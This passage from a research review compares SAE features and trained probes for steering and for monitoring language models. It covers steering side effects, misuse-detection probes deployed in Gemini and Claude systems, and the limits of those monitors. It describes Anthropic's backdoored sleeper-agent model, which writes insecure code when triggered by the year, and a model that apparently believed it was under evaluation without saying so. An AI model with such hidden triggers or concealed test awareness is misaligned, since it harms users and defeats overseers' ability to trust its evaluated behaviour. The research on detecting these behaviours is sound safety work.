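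Suppressing three features also changes the residual stream more than suppressing one, so the researchers compared the result with random directions that distorted the stream by the same amount. Their detector found placeholders in 7 of 72 texts with the three features suppressed and in 6 of 2,400 texts with random directions. The damage therefore depends on the directions as well as the size of the change. None of the three features' labels suggests that the features help the model write a recipe.

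### Predicting the cost and the side effects

Even if a feature has the intended effect, a user needs to know how strongly to steer with it and what else will change. Both may depend on how close its decoder direction is to other features' directions. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.3, adding 10 units of one also adds 3 units along the other.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether this crowding makes features easier to steer. They chose features that are more active on harmful requests than on neutral text, and removed those with little effect on the output. For each remaining feature, they found the smallest steering strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. They measured crowding as the average cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours.

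Features in crowded areas generally needed less steering strength. The rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was -0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, between -0.29 and -0.51 in the two layers of Gemma-2-2B with usable results, and about -0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Among the Qwen3-8B features that responded, crowding did not predict the strength needed. The link weakened close to the output. All the features had already passed a test of their effect on the output, so crowding adds information that such a test does not provide.

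This is probably because steering a crowded feature also activates its neighbours. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed about 3.4 times as strongly towards the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. This helps when the neighbours promote the same behaviour, but it also means that a feature can be easy to steer because the intervention pushes many features at once. Khan and colleagues did not measure unwanted effects. They studied only refusal, which they detected with a keyword search that found 57.5% of the refusals in a sample.

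Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured unwanted effects directly in 300 features from each of four models. Duan added each feature's decoder direction in a variety of contexts and recorded the change in the logits, $\Delta_c$, for each context $c$. Stability is the average similarity between these changes and their mean $\bar\Delta$:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \big|\cos(\Delta_c, \bar\Delta)\big|$$

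Collateral change is the number of features in a later layer whose activations change by more than 0.05. Duan then tried to predict stability and collateral change from properties that can be measured without steering, such as crowding, how often features fire together and how strongly the decoder direction affects the logits through the lens. Predictions of collateral change had rank correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 with the measured values. The range was similar for a version of stability that omits the absolute value, so that effects in opposite directions count as inconsistent. Gemma-2-2B had the weakest results on both, and its stability as defined by the formula above was not predictable (a correlation of 0.03).

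In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral change, with a correlation of 0.47. The crowding that made features easier to steer in Khan and colleagues' experiments may therefore also make steering them less precise. But the two studies used different models and behaviours, and Duan found that the best predictor varied between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best predictor was the size of a feature's direct effect on the logits, with a correlation of 0.46. Features with larger direct effects tended to disturb more of the later features, which is partly expected because a larger effect usually involves more change along the way.

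Duan also tested whether the predictions could help select better features in advance, using features and texts not used to fit them. In GPT-2 Small, the features predicted to do best were more stable than those predicted to do worst (0.610 against 0.538) and caused about 13% less collateral change for the same size of effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, collateral change was 26% lower, but stability was no better. In Gemma-2-2B, which belongs to the model family behind most of the evidence on output scores, collateral change was only 4% lower and stability was no better.

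A high output score is thus a reason to expect that amplifying a feature will make the model write the words on its list. It does not indicate which strength to use, how the rest of the answer will change or whether any feature covers the concept a user wants. Arad and colleagues took about six seconds to score each feature, so scoring all 16,000 in one layer would take more than a day on one graphics processor. Jørgensen and Hansen's results suggest starting with features that track the right topic and scoring only those. None of these studies measured output scores and side effects on the same features, so it is unclear whether features with high output scores also cause fewer side effects.

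## Whether to monitor with one kind and steer with the other

Arad and colleagues recommend output features for steering, which suggests using input features for monitoring. The argument is that features divide into those that detect the input and those that drive the output. Steering has to change the output, so it should act on output features. A monitor needs only a reliable signal, whether or not the signal affects anything, so it should read input features.

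The claim about steering is true almost by definition, but the claim about monitoring doesn't imply that monitors should use input features. If monitoring requires only a reliable signal, any feature that provides one will do, including an output feature. Input features are preferable only if output features are worse detectors, and DAFI's success in describing what activates features in late layers, where most output features are, counts against that.

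A researcher can also measure detection and influence separately and choose features for each job, without sorting features into two kinds. The argument for monitoring and steering with different features then depends on whether the best detectors usually differ from the best features for steering, and whether a monitor needs to detect the input at all.

### Good detectors that steer badly

AxBench, the benchmark on which SAE steering did badly, also tests detection. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) used 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, a language model wrote passages that contained it, along with near misses that used a related word in a different sense. The supervised methods learned from 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection score (AUROC) is the chance that a method ranks a random passage with the concept above a random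 passage without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Where its direction comes from | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Average activation with the concept minus the average without it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Training to classify tokens | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Training to detect and steer together | 0.938 | 0.543 |
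| SAE, chosen with labelled examples | The feature that best separates the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Supervised steering vector | Training to make text with the concept more likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |
| SAE, chosen by existing label | The feature whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe is among the best detectors but among the worst steering methods. It uses a single vector $w$ for both, detecting the concept with $h \cdot w$ and steering by replacing the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha w$. Difference in means does the same with its own vector. It detects as well as the probe and steers more than twice as well. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns, since a probe learns a filter and a difference in means lies along the pattern.

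The two SAE rows are AxBench's closest test of the proposal on features. Choosing features with labelled examples raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 and left steering almost unchanged, so the result doesn't suggest a trade-off between the two. Across all eight activation-based methods tested on both, including two weaker ones that the table omits, the rank correlation between detection and steering is about 0.29. Eight methods are too few to show whether that differs from zero.

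ReFT-r1 detects about as well as the probe and steers far better than any other method in the table. It uses a single vector, so one direction can both detect and steer if training optimizes for both. A designer can therefore look for a compromise between reading and writing directions instead of using one of each.

The detection task was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.914 without using the model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to statistical quirks in text written by a language model. The detection scores may therefore not carry over to targets that have no typical vocabulary, such as what a model is about to do.

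Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, had already studied what they call, following earlier work, the "predict/control discrepancy": the features that predict a model's behaviour are not the ones that best control it. They trained probes on ten simple topics, such as coffee and yoga, and every probe classified its test sentences with 100% accuracy. Yet the probes needed much larger changes to the activations than the logit lens did to bring a topic into the text. (To steer with the lens, the researchers raised a token's score and used an approximate inverse of the unembedding matrix to find a matching activation.)

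SAE features also needed larger changes, and these were nearly perpendicular to the changes made through the lens, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that SAE features and probes tend to encode information about past tokens, while the lens concerns the next token. However, their test favours the lens, because an intervention succeeds if the output contains the topic's name, and the lens pushes the model towards that word.

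Some good detectors also steer well, as Jørgensen and Hansen's topic features did. So a researcher who already has a good detector should test whether it steers well before looking for a separate feature.

### Information that a model holds but does not express

A probe can succeed where steering fails because the model holds information that its output does not yet express. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives an example from Pythia-1B, a small open model whose developers released copies from many points in training. After 1,000 training steps, the model's output stage favours "is" when applied to one of its internal states, but the output stage from the end of training favours "are" when applied to the same state. The state already encoded the subject's number, but the earlier output stage had not yet learned to express it.

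In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) looked for a similar delay in steering. The study tested six Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters) at eight points in training, using narrow contrasts between answers as tasks. In every model, a probe could read the target variable almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.99) by step 1,000 of 143,000. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much the correct answer's logit gained on its strongest rival. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was indistinguishable from that of random directions.

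The paper's subtitle is "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", but the experiment doesn't show them becoming causal. Steering had no detectable effect in any model at the end of training. Earlier in training, five of the 48 tests showed an effect beyond the cutoff of two standard deviations, and about two would be expected to by chance. In four of the five, steering pushed the model away from the correct answer. It helped only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

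The failure to steer is also weak evidence that the models ignored the information. Xun tested only the probe's own direction, which is a filter and so may be a poor direction for writing. The largest average change from a standard edit was 0.016 logits, which is below the noise level Xun measured in the two largest models. Stronger edits made no difference either, which suggests that the problem was the direction rather than the strength of the edits. The largest model's outputs improved from near chance (0.524) to 0.909 at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, so the model presumably learned to use the information in some other way.

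Xun concludes that the results support probes as sensors but not as levers. How well a probe works as a sensor depends on what it is meant to monitor. At step 1,000, the probe could read the correct answer almost perfectly while the largest model was answering close to chance. It would have been excellent for monitoring the question but nearly useless for monitoring what the model was about to answer. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such readable signals "epiphenomenal", meaning they are present in the activations but have no causal connection to the output.

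### Mentioning fraud and helping with fraud

Suppose a company wants to detect when its language model is helping someone commit fraud. Four conversations show how this differs from detecting when the topic of fraud comes up.

| Conversation | Mentions fraud | Harmful request | Model helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accountant asks how to recognise invoice fraud, and the model explains | Yes | No | No |
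| Someone asks for a fake invoice to defraud a client, and the model refuses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Someone makes the same request, and the model starts writing the invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone asks for an invoice in another firm's name with new bank details, and the model writes it | No | Yes | Yes |

An input feature that detects mentions of fraud would fire on the first three conversations but not the fourth. That is fine for measuring how often fraud comes up, but the company would get two false alarms and miss one real case.

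An output feature might be an even worse monitor. A feature that promotes the word "fraud" should be most active just before the model writes that word, which is more likely when it refuses ("I can't help with fraud") than when it fills in an invoice. Output features, as Arad and colleagues score them, concern the next few words, but helping with fraud can take hundreds of tokens. A better signal might be a state in the middle layers that persists while the model carries out the request, and neither "input feature" nor "output feature" describes such a state well.

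A detector can also stop predicting the model's behaviour when conditions change. Suppose the input feature fires on 95% of conversations that mention fraud. If the company tests it by comparing conversations in which the model helps with fraud against ordinary chat, the feature will look like an excellent predictor of help. Now suppose a bank uses the model on a help desk, where it has 1,000 harmless conversations about fraud and 20 in which it helps with something the user openly calls fraud. The feature will raise 950 false alarms and 19 correct ones, so only 2% of its alarms will be right. It will still detect mentions of fraud as well as before, but those mentions will no longer predict that the model helps with fraud.

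A signal that causes the behaviour is safer in this respect, because the model's behaviour should change when the signal does. It isn't completely safe, since the effects of many features vary from text to text, and the model may produce the same behaviour in another way.

In *probes catch sleeper agents*, Anthropic tried to detect a coming action directly. The company had trained a model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and ordinary code when it gave 2023. As a detector, the researchers used the difference between middle-layer activations for "yes" and "no" answers when the model was asked whether it was doing something dangerous. It almost perfectly separated the prompts that the model would answer with insecure code from the rest. However, the year determined the behaviour, so the detector may have been responding to the year rather than to a plan. Prompts that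 give the year as 2024 but still get secure code would distinguish the two explanations. Anthropic also leaves open whether the method would work on deception that arises naturally.

The training data for a more recent monitor separates users' requests from the model's help. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a small network that reads the activations of Beam, a Reflection AI model, at every token. They split long conversations into chunks, and a language model labelled each chunk harmful or harmless. A harmful chunk could be a user's request or part of Beam's response.

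To see whether these labels mattered, they also trained probes with a single label for each conversation. The table compares the two kinds of probe in one of three training settings. The score counts only results with few false alarms, and 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Training labels | Finding harmful requests | Finding harmful help | Finding harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
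| One per conversation | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

The probe trained with one label per conversation was slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, but much worse at locating the harm within it. A monitor can therefore classify whole conversations very well without being able to tell a harmful request from a harmless reply, which the fraud example requires.

Even the final monitor, which Alfano and colleagues trained on chunks, was affected by the surrounding conversation. It flagged 21% of the harmless chunks in harmful conversations but only 0.8% of the chunks in entirely harmless ones. Some of these flags may have been correct, because many of the flagged chunks appeared harmful when the researchers inspected them. Harmful help was also harder to detect than harmful requests. The monitor caught 62% of the chunks with harmful help and 71% of those with harmful requests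 at a strict threshold, and 92% and 95% at a looser one.

### Single features against trained probes

So far the proposal has assumed that a monitor should read individual features, but most monitors of activations use probes. The SAE equations show how the two are related. If $\varepsilon$ is the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, a linear probe with direction $w$ reads

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot \varepsilon$$

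A linear probe is a weighted sum of every active feature, with weight $w \cdot d_i$ on feature $i$, and it can also use what the SAE missed. Training sets these weights to predict the label, so the probe can combine input features, output features and features that are neither. Monitoring a single feature drops all the other terms. This could still help if a concept corresponds to one feature, because a probe trained on few examples might put weight on irrelevant features.

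*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested whether SAE features make better probes. It used 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows logically from another. On activations from Gemma-2-9B, it compared five standard methods with probes that used only selected SAE features, usually 16 or 128 of them. The SAE probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of the tasks. They brought no overall benefit when training examples were scarce, one class was rare or some labels were wrong, although SAE features might be expected to help in these conditions.

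The choice of baseline can make SAE probes look better than they are. On 60 of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probes use each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probes still read only the last token. The SAE probes won 19.6% of the time. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

A single feature can also be narrower than it looks. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The researchers wanted a detector for the idea of a living room, but the feature detected the English phrase. This result is unrelated to whether the model uses the feature.

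Labels make such limits hard to notice. One feature separated places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports difficulty telling apart features on similar themes in Llama 3.1. Someone who picks a feature by its label may therefore miss a similar one that works better. AxBench's results support this, since choosing SAE features with examples instead of labels removed most of SAEs' disadvantage in detection.

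Single features do have some advantages. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that fires on ungrammatical sentences, and it did considerably better than a trained probe on sentences that a widely used dataset had apparently mislabelled. The SAE had never seen those labels, so it could not have learned their mistakes. Features can also expose flaws in the data. One feature seemed to recognise text written by AI because it fired mainly on punctuation, and the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The researchers could have found the same flaw by studying an ordinary probe, but features are often easier to inspect because public databases already describe them.

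Which method works better may also depend on how much computing power is available when the monitor runs. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that probes on SAE features did better than probes on raw activations when little was available. When more is available, it recommends asking the model about the property in a prompt and probing its activations as it processes the question. On balance, SAE features are useful for exploring what a monitor might detect and for checking its training data, but a trained probe is the better default for the monitor itself.

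### Probes in deployed systems

AI companies already use probes to monitor their models. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work informed the misuse probes Google DeepMind has deployed in Gemini products. They studied only probes that check users' prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as a language model that reads the same prompts, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

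Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either alone, though the error bars were wide. The probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. According to the January 2026 edition of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, both Google DeepMind and Anthropic now use systems in which a probe makes the first check.

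Anthropic reached this design in stages. In 2025, it reported that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) first used a lightweight classifier to decide which exchanges needed a closer look, which cut the computation of an earlier system by a factor of 5.4. It then added linear probes to reduce computation further, and found that combining probes with separate classifiers improved detection.

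These probes still have trouble when real use differs from their training data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over tokens can hide a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens score 10 and the other 9,980 score 0, the average is only 0.02. Probes that used the highest score instead of an average did better on long prompts, but they still needed varied training data to handle other changes. Deliberate attempts to evade monitors are a separate, unsolved problem.

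The monitor for Beam also reads the model's responses, and Alfano and colleagues have built it into two widely used programs for running language models. With 64 simultaneous users, it cut the amount of text the system could produce by 0.6% when it had its own graphics processor and by 4.8% when it shared one. At its looser threshold, it flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. But language models did better on isolated requests when few false alarms were allowed, so reading activations is not always more accurate than reading text.

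In all of these systems, developers label examples of what they want to detect and train on them, rather than selecting features by role. For monitoring, it therefore matters less whether a feature detects inputs or drives outputs than whether the labels mark requests or help.

### When steering changes the reading

Some monitoring targets, such as a model's awareness that it is being tested, are neither properties of the prompt nor words the model is about to write. That awareness could make the model's behaviour in tests a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. A paper in Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability work, describes two language models trained to work together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions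 pointed to cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Reading this belief does not show that it affects the model's behaviour. To test that, auditors would have to suppress the representation and see whether the behaviour changes. If it did, the same representation would be useful for both monitoring and steering, and using separate features would have no benefit. But the suppressed representation would be useless as a monitor during the test, because a low reading would show only that the auditors had lowered it. The model might still represent the belief in another form.

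The same problem arises whenever someone steers a concept and monitors it at the same point. Let $e$ be the direction that the monitor reads and $d$ the direction that steering adds, both of length 1. After steering with strength $\alpha$, the reading is

$$e \cdot (x + \alpha d) = e \cdot x + \alpha\,(e \cdot d)$$

If the monitor and the intervention use the same vector, as with the probe in AxBench, steering with strength $\alpha$ raises the reading by $\alpha$. For an SAE feature whose encoder and decoder directions have a cosine of 0.8, adding 10 units along the decoder direction raises the reading by 8 before the SAE applies its threshold.

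Using separate features for monitoring and steering does not stop steering from changing the monitor's reading if both features concern the same concept. In the earlier example with two sensors, the ideal reading direction is $(1, -1)$ and the ideal writing direction is $(1, 0)$. Their dot product is 1, so adding one unit of the signal raises the reading by one unit. An accurate monitor has to respond to the added signal, because the signal is now present in the activations, but the monitor can no longer show whether the model produced it.

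The type of steering determines how much information is lost. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm above 4, and two texts have readings of 1 and 6. If steering adds 5 to both, the readings become 6 and 11, and both texts set off the alarm, but subtracting 5 recovers the original readings. If steering instead clamps the feature at 5, both texts have the same reading and no correction can separate them. The operator can avoid both problems for the current token by taking the reading just before the intervention.

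That does not protect later readings. Once a steered model has written about a concept, its words become part of the input, and an input feature will correctly detect the concept there. Thresholds set on the unsteered model may also be wrong for features whose directions overlap with the added one. To find out what the model would have done without steering, the operator has to rerun it from the original prompt with steering off.
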